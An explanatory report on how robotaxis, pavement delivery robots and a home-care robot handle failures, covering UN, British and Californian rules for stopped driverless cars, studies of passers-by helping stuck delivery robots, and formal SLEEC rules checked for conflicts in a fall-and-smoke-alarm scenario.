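British terminology had already moved in this direction. According to the British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), its January 2020 definition required a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June the purpose was only to "reduce the risk of a crash". The newer wording better fits a car that stops in a live lane, which is rarely the safest possible state. But it is also easier to satisfy, since almost any stop reduces some risk, so a minimum standard becomes more necessary.

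### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on motorways and similar roads while a person sits in the driver's seat. When the car needs that person to drive, it issues a *transition demand*. If the person does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts to stop, unless a severe failure forces it to act sooner. It switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car that holds 130 km/h for the ten seconds and then brakes at that rate travels about 520 metres before stopping.

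This does not help with a robotaxi, which has no driver to ask. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules that cover such vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two nearly identical versions because the countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 will apply under the 1958 agreement, in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, must each incorporate a Global Technical Regulation into their own law.

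Neither version binds robotaxis yet. A notification by the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and Regulation 185 fails only if more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That many are unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. In November GlobalAutoRegs listed 28 January 2027 as the possible date of entry into force. In the United States the rules may never apply in full. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may incorporate only parts of the text, or report in writing why it cannot incorporate it.

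The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. It must have a safety management system, submit a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitor its vehicles in use. The authority that approved a vehicle type can withdraw approval if the vehicles do not conform. The rules distinguish features that need a person to take over from those that don't, but both kinds must be able to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition.

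GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance, under which the requirements set out when the car needs to reach the condition but not how it gets there or where it stops. The car should be at a standstill with its parking brake on. The listed examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space, so the guidance does not include Smith's floor.

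SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed making the guidance stricter by making clear that both kinds of feature, after leaving the conditions they were designed for, must aim to stop somewhere safe where traffic rules allow it. The guidance was still in draft when the forum's working party took it up in September.

SAE's *ADS* (2026) also points out a gap in the reporting duties. A manufacturer must report that a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But according to SAE, it need not report that a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a fleet could block fire stations every week and have no failures to report. The authorities would lack the evidence they need to tighten the rule.

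### Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a general test of how the vehicle drives. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A set of safety principles will explain the standard. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, from the law firm CMS, reports that the aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

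The comparison with a careful and competent driver is demanding for a car that depends on a data connection. A driver whose phone loses its signal keeps driving, or at worst parks to look at a map, and would not stop in front of a fire station. A company could object that the standard applies to overall safety rather than to each manoeuvre, and the Act's phrase "acceptably low risk" gives this objection some support. A single bad stop would probably not breach the standard, but a design that makes such stops likely could do so.

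The Act divides responsibility according to who is in the car:

- If a person able to take over is on board, the Act calls that person the *user-in-charge*. The car may issue a transition demand, and the person has a set period in which to respond. Until it ends, the person is generally not liable for the way the car drives. The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.
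- If nobody has that role, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them.
- In both cases, the company that obtained the authorisation answers for how the car drives.

The regulator can fine a company, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding or falsifying certain safety information is also a crime, and is close to what Cruise admitted in the United States. Separate government inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame, so a company has less reason to be defensive with them than with a regulator that can shut it down.

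Little of this is in operation yet. The part of the Act on permits for passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. But the government was still consulting on a draft of its safety principles that summer, until 9 September. The consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026), makes these principles the basis for deciding whether a vehicle can be authorised. A call for evidence on enforcement, incident investigation and other details had closed in March, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* notes that the government had yet to respond. Ministers could list vehicles as automated under a 2018 law, but as of June they had listed none, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

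### California's clocks

California's rules deal most directly with the people blocked by a stopped car. They consist of AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, and regulations the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, the shortest of the time limits. One call to Waymo's hotline during the blackout took more than 50 minutes. In a large emergency, a company can meet the limit only if the people answering calls are not also busy helping the cars.

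Local emergency officials can also send the companies a *geofence*, an electronic map of an area to keep clear. AB 1777 gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. That limit covers only giving the direction, so a car in a traffic jam could take much longer to get out. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* describes the cars' duty to leave as immediate and adds that a company that does not comply may have its permit suspended.

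The slowest procedure is for traffic violations. A police officer who sees a driverless car commit one can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that "just keeping score" may be enough. Austin's experience supports his point about fines, since $300 tickets did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. A record of violations matters more in California because the DMV can act on it. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, according to the trucking news site CDLLife. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and a narrower restriction would be easier to impose early.

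Companies must also give first responders access to a manual override and tell them how to remove a car from the road. This is sensible, but it rests on the idea that removing the car is partly the responders' job, which San Francisco's officials reject.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The manufacturer | The authorised company and the licensed operator | The company that runs the cars |
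| Where the car should stop | Draft guidance accepts a stop in the lane | Wherever is acceptably safe and legal | Outside an emergency geofence |
| Time limits | None for freeing a blocked road | Left largely to later regulations | 30 seconds for a call, two minutes for a geofence, 72 hours for a notice |
| After a breach | Loss of approval | Fines, orders, suspension or loss of authorisation | A notice, limits on the fleet, suspension of the permit |
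| Late 2026 | Due in force in January 2027 | Mostly not yet in operation | In force |

### A car in front of a fire station

Suppose an empty robotaxi loses its data connection at two in the morning. Its sensors, brakes and steering still work, but its software does not let it continue without a connection, so it stops in the road, blocking a fire station's exit, and turns on its hazard lights. A minute later, the station's crew receives a call to a house fire.

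Once Regulation 185 is in force, the first issue will be whether the car reached a mitigated risk condition. It probably did, since it is stationary and the regulation accepts a stop in the lane as an example. The fire crew would have a stronger case under SAE's wording, because a place that blocks a fire engine is unsafe and, in most countries, unlawful. Even so, the consequences would come months later, through the authority that approved the vehicle. The regulation covers the design and approval of vehicles and does not provide anyone for the crew to call.

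In Britain, a licensed operator would have to notice that the car had lost its connection and respond. The operator could not see through the car's cameras, but the loss of contact would alert it to the problem, and it would know the car's last reported position. The government has not finished the regulations and licence conditions that will determine how quickly somebody must reach the car. An inspector could later ask why the car could not park without a connection. If the cause was a design shared by the whole fleet, the regulator could order a change before it led to another failure.

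If a robotaxi in California loses its connection and blocks the exit while a fire crew is responding to a house fire, the crew can call the company and a person will answer within 30 seconds. That person cannot move the car without a connection. The city may send a geofence, which the company may pass on to its fleet within two minutes. This will keep other robotaxis away, but the disconnected car won't receive it. The quickest remaining option is the manual override, which requires a firefighter to get in and drive the car out of the way. The company has then met both deadlines, but neither required it to clear the exit.

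The consequences for the company are also uncertain. California's vehicle code forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway, but the DMV's new notices are for *moving* violations, and stopping in the wrong place may not be one. The company could get an ordinary parking ticket, but this would have little effect on it.

California has the best rules for this night because it alone of the three sets deadlines that a fire crew can use. But its fastest tools depend on the connection that has failed. A better rule would require the car to store its instructions on board. Because fire stations do not move, a car can store a map of their exits and avoid stopping near them. Combined with Smith's floor, such a rule would have sent this robotaxi to an ordinary stretch of kerb a little further on. It would help less if a car suddenly lost all its sensors or power, which would still require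 the override and a quick recovery crew.

### How much say a city should have

San Francisco cannot decide whether robotaxis operate on its streets, because the state issues the permits. The geofence is one of the few powers that local officials can use directly against a fleet. In Britain, by contrast, a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority before it can get a permit, and the government must consult the emergency services likely to be substantially affected. But the Act does not give fire chiefs a similar power to send an electronic order to a whole fleet during an emergency.

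SFCTA reports that San Francisco's supervisors wanted more than a geofence at the March 2026 hearing, and asked Waymo and the city's agencies to help develop communication protocols and plans for major emergencies with money from a federal grant. These proposals depend on cooperation and would not give the city any new means of enforcement.

The industry's main objection to local powers is that rules would vary from city to city. Companies and their trade association made this argument in 2024 against SB 915, a California bill that would have let cities regulate robotaxi services. The bill did not become law. A robotaxi can cross several city boundaries in one trip, and separate rules for brakes or software in each city would make little sense. The case for the new UN rules rests on the same concern, applied to countries.

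The cities reply that they bear the consequences. Their dispatchers wait on the phone and their firefighters move the cars, while the state bodies that issue permits have no crews on the street. Smith agrees that local officials are often among the best-informed people in this field and among those with the least power.

The patchwork argument is a strong objection to local rules on how a car must work, but a weak one to temporary orders to keep clear. Fire crews already close streets to all drivers without asking the state, and carmakers don't have to redesign anything as a result. Companies could reasonably fear that a hostile city would draw a geofence round half its area and leave it in place for a month. A time limit on each geofence and a requirement to record the emergency behind it would address that concern. Neither would help with a robotaxi that is already stuck. For that, San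 Francisco would need rules it does not yet have, such as a deadline for removing the car and a right to charge the company when a fire crew has to remove it.

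## Delivery robots that depend on passers-by

When a delivery robot gets stuck on the pavement, the person who frees it is often a passer-by who, unlike a fire crew moving a stranded robotaxi, is not on duty. These robots carry groceries and takeaway meals from shops to nearby customers. The model that researchers have studied most, made by Starship Technologies, has six wheels, stands about knee-high and weighs around 35 kg. It drives itself along pavements and across roads, and the customer unlocks its lid with a phone. A kerb, a snowdrift or a badly parked scooter can stop it, and sometimes a push is enough to get it going again.

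### Rescues and small accommodations

In December 2021, Anna Dobrosovestnova, a researcher at TU Wien, watched Starship's robots in Tallinn on four days, for one to two hours a day. *With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) reports what she saw, and her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), gives more detail. People helped a robot five times. Three times they cleared snow with a foot or gently pushed the robot, once somebody lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and once somebody pressed the button at a crossing. In the 194 social media posts she collected from that autumn, other people described helping robots themselves.

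Nobody can turn the five acts of help in so few hours into a rate, because Dobrosovestnova chose places near large fleets, snow covered the streets on two of the four days, and she also took notes outside her planned hours. Her count also leaves out robots that got stuck and received no help. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes a stuck robot that no pedestrian had helped. It worked itself out of the snow just as a police officer went to look, and the police then stopped the traffic so that it could cross.

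Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship's robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. They filmed about 12 hours of video on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. (Their later paper gives about six hours, presumably because two cameras ran at once.) They too filmed a person interrupting their walk to press a crossing button, but most of what they recorded was less noticeable. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited for the robot to pass before putting down a traffic cone. Two people walking side by side moved into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. A window cleaner stopped work to make room, told the slow robot to hurry up and gave it a little kick.

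Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and suggest it may matter more to a delivery than the occasional rescue. Marohn also looked at how pedestrians in West Hollywood veer, stop or change speed around robots, but the findings are preliminary because they rest on 25 observations.

Pittsburgh tested robots from the start-up Kiwibot from July to December 2021. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, researchers watched the robots, interviewed people who had come across them and took notes at public meetings. Dobrosovestnova cites it as finding that a lack of information was one of the main reasons people held back when a robot asked for help.

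### From a stuck wheel to a moving robot

Passers-by can help a robot only if they notice that it is in trouble. This is easy in snow, because the wheels spin or lift without moving the robot forward. Elsewhere, a stuck robot looks much like one working out a route. In the English recordings, wheelie bins repeatedly held up a robot for between 30 seconds and more than a minute, and scaffolding stopped one for a minute. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova watched a cyclist stop near a robot hanging half off the kerb at a busy crossing. He looked worried but unsure what to do, and the robot got itself back onto the pavement just as he was about to dismount.

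A robot's signals do not always make clear where it intends to go or when it needs help. A Starship developer told Dobrosovestnova that movement would probably be the strongest sign of a robot's intended direction, but that the company often relies on lights because they are safe. Sound can be misleading too. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked with a delivery robot through crowded streets, reports that the robot honked only when a person blocked its path. It made no sound or spoken request when the obstacle was a banner, a delivery box or another robot, even though some of these were among the easiest obstacles for a passer-by to move.

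A clear message seems to help. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot with a peephole through which people could read what it was uncertain about, such as a pile of leaves and a puddle. Passers-by helped the robot 29 times. They had read the message first in 27 cases and worked out the problem for themselves in the other two. These figures leave out anyone who read the message and walked on. One participant disliked the idea and thought a robot should simply be on or off.

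Starship's robots can play a spoken request for help, but a remote worker decides when. The company's developers told Dobrosovestnova that they had not expected strangers to help the robots and added the request only after seeing people do it. Remote workers could also sound a siren when somebody interfered with a robot. After reviewing videos of such incidents, the company made the siren automatic. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that their research does not cover the remote workers' side, since filming on the street cannot show how many robots each worker looks after or how often workers intervene.

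Many of the people Dobrosovestnova interviewed helped the robots because they thought of the customer waiting for the food. One vendor compared it to helping when someone's bag falls in the street, and a mother wanted to set an example for her children. Many also found the robots cute.

After a successful push, the robot drives on. But some kinds of help make things worse. Lifting a robot takes its wheels off the ground, which can make it harder for the robot to work out where it is. Drivers who stop to let a robot cross may also end up waiting for it while it waits for the road to clear.

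### The robot on the ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street in Pittsburgh, in her power wheelchair. She was a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, which was testing Starship's robots. On the far side, one of them stood motionless on the curb cut, the short ramp from the road to the pavement. According to her account, published by NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the robot still had not moved when the walk signal was ending. She forced her chair up the kerb next to the ramp. Girma (2020) quotes her as saying this caused a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

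The university paused the tests less than two hours after she described the incident on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). Hers was the second such complaint that month. The Spoon reported that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a robot had blocked her on a pavement.

The pause was short. *After food-delivery robots were benched, Pitt tests putting them back* (Schackner, 2019) reported on 1 November that testing had resumed the week before. According to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, Starship changed its software before testing resumed, and the university declared the service operational in January.

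The robot had probably not broken down. Ackerman explained that the robots waited on the ramp before crossing the road. If so, there was no technical failure to recover from, and the robots needed to wait somewhere else. Like the robotaxi in front of the fire station, this robot was stable but had stopped in a place that somebody else urgently needed. Ackerman could hardly have pushed a 35 kg robot up the ramp from the road with the traffic about to start.

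Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, had a similar encounter. She stood with her guide dog and hoped that a robot would detect her and roll away, but it did not move. A flashing light or a spoken request does little to help a pedestrian who cannot see or hear it.

Starship's developers told Dobrosovestnova that they now consult wheelchair users in most places where the robots operate and are improving the detection of wheelchairs and pushchairs. One of them observed that neither a wheelchair nor a robot can easily get off the kerb to let the other pass. This seems a good reason for the robot to keep away from ramps unless it is crossing. The university accepted the robots after about a week, but this does not show that the people who had complained also accepted them.

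### Chicago, Glendale and the new rules

Chicago licensed Coco Robotics in November 2024, and its competitor Serve Robotics started there in September 2025. The city wanted to know whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*). La Spata, the city council member for the 1st Ward, then asked residents about expanding the service. Nearly 84 per cent of the more than 750 respondents strongly opposed sharing the pavement with the robots (CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East*). La Spata refused the expansion, although people who dislike the robots were probably more likely to reply.

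In March 2026, robots from the two companies shattered two bus shelters within a week. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that company staff responded and cleared up the glass. On 31 August, a cluster of Coco robots blocked a pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error that had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This is again the weakness of a uniform fleet, in which one error can affect many robots at once. A passer-by can do much less about that than about one robot stuck in a snowdrift.

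Other cities have set their own limits. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* covers San Francisco and Toronto, and Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports Glendale's decision.

| City | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chicago | A pilot that ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts |
| Glendale, California | A one-year pilot for two companies with 30 robots each; the city may cancel with 30 days' notice |
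| San Francisco | Robots only in less busy parts of the city |
| Toronto | No robots on pavements since 2021 |

In Glendale, councillor Elen Asatryan also pressed for shorter deadlines for companies to respond to broken-down robots. Such deadlines directly address recovery, because a company that must reach a robot quickly cannot leave it and hope that somebody will push it.

Opposition is not universal. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the official in charge of the programme told Next City that complaints were infrequent (*Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). Even in Chicago, Serve expanded to the South Side in December (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026).

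### Courtesy or subsidy

Some Estonians who commented online in 2021 called the rescues free labour and thought people should let the robots rust. *Helping-as-Work and Helping-as-Care* (Dobrosovestnova and Reinboth, 2023) examines this complaint through two readings of the help. On one reading, it is unpaid work, because it contributes a little to a delivery that earns a company money. Smith made a similar point about first responders and robotaxis. On the other reading, it is care, mostly for other people, such as the customer waiting for the delivery. Dobrosovestnova concludes that neither reading covers everything.

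An invented example shows why each side finds its own view obvious. A fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, and on one trip in 50 a stranger frees a stuck robot in ten seconds. If each push saves a technician a 20-minute journey, the company saves 6 hours and 40 minutes of paid work a day, which is nearly a full-time job. The 20 strangers together give up 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and they see their help as ordinary courtesy.

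Starship's best defence is that it does not rely on help from passers-by. One of its developers told Dobrosovestnova that the company avoids crossings where somebody must press a button, even if the detour adds five minutes. Researchers saw people press buttons for robots in both Estonia and England, so the company has not always avoided such crossings. But if the robots would finish nearly all their trips without help, "subsidy" is too strong a word for the rescues.

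The objection is harder to answer when robots are designed to attract help. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) proposes playful requests. Dobrosovestnova objects that a playful nudge can still manipulate people into working for a company. Asking plainly for help and telling people what is wrong and who owns the robot would avoid most of this problem, because they could then decide for themselves.

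The complaint is stronger when people have to make room for a robot. A passer-by can ignore a robot in the snow, but someone who meets a moving one on a narrow pavement has to do something. Josh Robertson, who started a petition against Chicago's robots, complained that his family had instinctively moved out of a robot's way in a space meant for pedestrians. The burden is heaviest for people who, like Ackerman, cannot step aside. A fee for using the pavement could pay for better ramps, but the money would not have helped Ackerman out of the road. Next City reports that Washington, D.C. and West Hollywood are working with robot companies on new sources of revenue.

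### When the novelty wears off

In Tallinn in 2021, few people ignored the robots completely, and many stopped to take pictures. Such interest may not last. *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) reports that Starship had operated in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020. By the time of the filming, people in these English towns rarely paid the robots any attention, although they still made room for them and somebody still pressed a button. This suggests that people keep accommodating the robots after their curiosity fades. However, the comparison is between different countries in different weather, and nobody filmed the English towns when their robots were new.

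Familiarity may increase help for a while. A Tallinn resident told Dobrosovestnova that rescues had become more common after the press reported them, because people had at first been unsure whether a robot in the snow was supposed to be there, though this is only one person's impression. The number of robots probably matters too, since someone who enjoys freeing one robot each winter may feel differently about freeing one every morning.

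To find out, researchers would need a record of every unplanned stop over several winters, including how long it lasted and whether the robot, a remote worker, a technician or a stranger ended it. Starship could supply much of this, but perhaps not all. One of its developers said that until about six months before the interview, the company discovered a broken flag only when the robot returned in the evening. The company may know even less about a two-second push that left no damage.

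## A home-care robot with written social and legal rules

A home-care robot may be alone with its user when the user falls. Calling for help is not always the right response, because some people who fall are unhurt and do not want an ambulance. Researchers at the University of York and several other universities want engineers to settle such questions before the robot enters the home. They write the requirements as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Software can check these rules for contradictions and, in some recent work, enforce them while the robot is running.

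The main example in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) is the robot from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), which supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project worked with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks for the robot. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders, and it calls emergency support if it detects a fire or a person on the floor. ALMI is a prototype, and its demonstration video shows a simulated fall. The failures below are faults that researchers found in rules and designs, not accidents.

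### From a principle to a rule

Ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users draw up the rules together. They begin with a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. A robot has no sensor for autonomy, so the group chooses a practical stand-in, or *proxy*, in this case the user's assent. They then match the proxy to something the robot can do, such as asking the user and recognising the spoken answer. Finally, they write a rule for how the robot must respond to that answer.

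The group may have to return to the previous step and change the robot's capabilities. If a rule requires information that the robot cannot obtain, the engineers must add a capability, and if a capability causes problems that no rule can solve, they may have to remove it. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors. Calinescu and colleagues expect some projects to fail at this stage, and they consider it a good outcome to cancel a robot that cannot meet its norms.

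People also add exceptions to rules as they think of harder cases. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) discusses a nursing-home robot that must open the curtains when a resident asks. If the resident is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. If the resident is also highly distressed, it opens them. Each of these exceptions is a *defeater*, an "unless" clause that suspends or replaces the rule in stated circumstances.

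A SLEEC rule therefore has a fixed form: when a trigger occurs, the robot must respond, usually within a stated time, unless a defeater applies. Triggers and responses are events, and their names start with a capital letter. The conditions in a defeater are measures, which the robot can read when needed, and their names start with a small letter. Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI, each written with "when" and "then", plus "unless" if there is a defeater. The table lists their parts.

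| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser, at most 10 minutes later | If userOccupied is true, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport, at most 2 minutes later | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport, at most 4 minutes later | If humanAssents is false, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

R1 requires the robot to announce a meal within ten minutes, or to postpone the reminder if the user is busy with something private, but does not specify how much later the reminder must come. R2 requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but forbids one during those same four minutes if the user does not assent.

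Troquard and colleagues show that, in strict logic, "the robot calls unless the user refuses" covers only the case in which the user does not refuse. The response written into the defeater alone determines what happens after a refusal. In R3 this response is a four-minute ban on calling, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. The word "unless" can therefore mislead, because in everyday speech the sentence suggests that the robot never calls after a refusal.

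### A refusal and a smoke alarm

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and soon afterwards the smoke alarm sounds. R2 now requires the call that R3 forbids. Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three minutes in the text. The calculation here uses four minutes.

If the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 sets a deadline of *a* + 2 minutes. R3 forbids a call until minute 4. The robot has no permitted moment to call if the deadline comes no later than the end of the ban, so the two rules are impossible to obey together when

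a + 2 ≤ 4, which means a ≤ 2.

| Alarm after the fall | R2 deadline | End of the R3 ban | Time in which a call obeys both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 2:30 | 4:00 | None |
| 1:30 | 3:30 | 4:00 | None |
| 2:30 | 4:30 | 4:00 | 30 seconds |
| 3:30 | 5:30 | 4:00 | 90 seconds |
| 4:30 | 6:30 | 4:00 | 2 minutes |

An alarm in the first two minutes forces the robot to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 2:30, the robot can obey both, but only by waiting a minute and a half while the kitchen may be burning, which hardly anyone would want. With a three-minute ban, only an alarm in the first minute would force the robot to break a rule.

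Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. If the alarm follows the fall, the robot then always has at least a minute to call, because the earliest possible deadline is minute 2. The same deadlock can still occur if the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot does not call at once, and the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm. The robot then has 30 seconds left to report the fire but is banned from calling for one minute. Reporting every fire immediately would avoid the deadlock, but R2 does not require this.

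Letting the smoke alarm override the refusal is a better repair than shortening the ban. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm this priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules, but neither version of their printed rules includes it. Adding it as a defeater would remove the conflict whichever event came first, and would keep the user's refusal in force for the full four minutes when there is no fire. Shortening the ban weakens the refusal after every fall, although the conflict arises only when there is also a smoke alarm.

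### A person who cannot answer

R3 treats everyone who does not assent in the same way. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot must not call an ambulance. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that no sequence of events leads to a call for an unresponsive person on the floor. Read strictly, the printed rule allows a call after four minutes, but nothing requires one, so under either reading the robot has no duty to call an ambulance for the person who most needs it.

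The proposed remedy is a new measure, userResponsive. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use image or sound recognition to look for a reply. The revised rule, R3′, starts the same way, but its defeater becomes "unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute", so a refusal now counts only if the user can respond.

| The user on the floor | What R3′ requires |
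|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | A call within four minutes |
| Does not respond | A call within four minutes |
| Responds and refuses | No call for one minute, then no requirement either way |
| Responds but gives no clear answer | The same as after a refusal |

The revised rule, R3′, leaves much unspecified after the first minute. A robot obeys it whether it calls an ambulance 61 seconds after a clear refusal or goes back to cooking the pasta. If the user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, R3′ does not clearly require the robot to call unless it registers a new fall. A further rule could require the robot to ask again every minute and to call as soon as the user stops responding. That rule would also need to limit how often the robot asks, because a person who has said no five times may reasonably want it to stop.

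### The call that came a minute late

Even a sound rule is useless if the robot carries it out too slowly. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design in which the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. They describe this design in RoboChart, a graphical language for modelling robots, and a program checks the model against R3. The program looks for a sequence of events that breaks the rule and prints it as a counterexample. If each unit of time in the counterexample is a minute, the sequence is:

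| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot tells the user that it is time to eat |
| 1 | It starts fetching ingredients, and the user falls |
| 4 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 6 | It registers the user's assent and calls emergency support |

The robot called five minutes after the fall, one minute too late, even though the user had agreed to the call. It spent three of those minutes on the ingredients. If it had dropped them immediately and the other steps had taken the same time, it would have called after two minutes. A person reading the rules would not have found this fault, because it lies in the order of the robot's actions.

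The check covers only the model. Other tools can turn a verified model into the robot's code, which reduces the risk that programmers introduce new mistakes. But if the model assumes that the robot reaches the user in one minute, the real call may still be late when a chair blocks the robot's way.

### Comparing pairs and checking the whole set

Two methods can find faults in the rules before anyone has designed the robot. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present one that compares rules in pairs. Their software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for timed events in which a "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. A model checker, which systematically searches possible sequences of events, then checks each pair for conflicts, where no robot could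 always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. This method finds the clash between the refusal and the smoke alarm.

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024) combined these steps in one software environment in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic*. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help people understand and repair the faults. Lawyers and ethicists need this help because they can usually read the rules but not the output of a model checker.

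Some faults appear only when three or more rules interact. Suppose one rule requires a request to open the curtains to trigger a signal at once, and another requires the curtains to be open within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule requiring open curtains within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant, but comparing the rules two at a time would not reveal this. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore translate the whole set of rules into logical formulas and use a program to test whether any sequence of events can satisfy them. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, looks for five kinds of fault.

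| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering a rule always leads to a clash | One rule opens the curtains on request and another forbids it |
| Situational conflict | The clash occurs only in some circumstances | A refusal followed by a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply this one | The 30-minute curtain rule |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit something that people want to prevent | The robot may ignore a user who refuses help and then faints |
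| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is there to do | The robot never calls for an unconscious user |

The order of repairs matters because, as *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a conflict between rules can hide other faults. The program considers only sequences of events that obey all the rules. If two rules clash whenever a user falls, no such sequence contains a fall, so the program cannot find other problems that might follow one.

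Feng and colleagues tried their method on nine systems, including a robot that dresses patients, software that makes driverless cars give way to emergency vehicles, and ALMI. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and three engineers, wrote 233 rules for the systems. After each check, the people who wrote the rules judged which reported faults were real.

| Fault | Real faults in all nine systems | Real faults in ALMI | False alarms in all nine |
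|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 1 | 6 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 4 | 6 |

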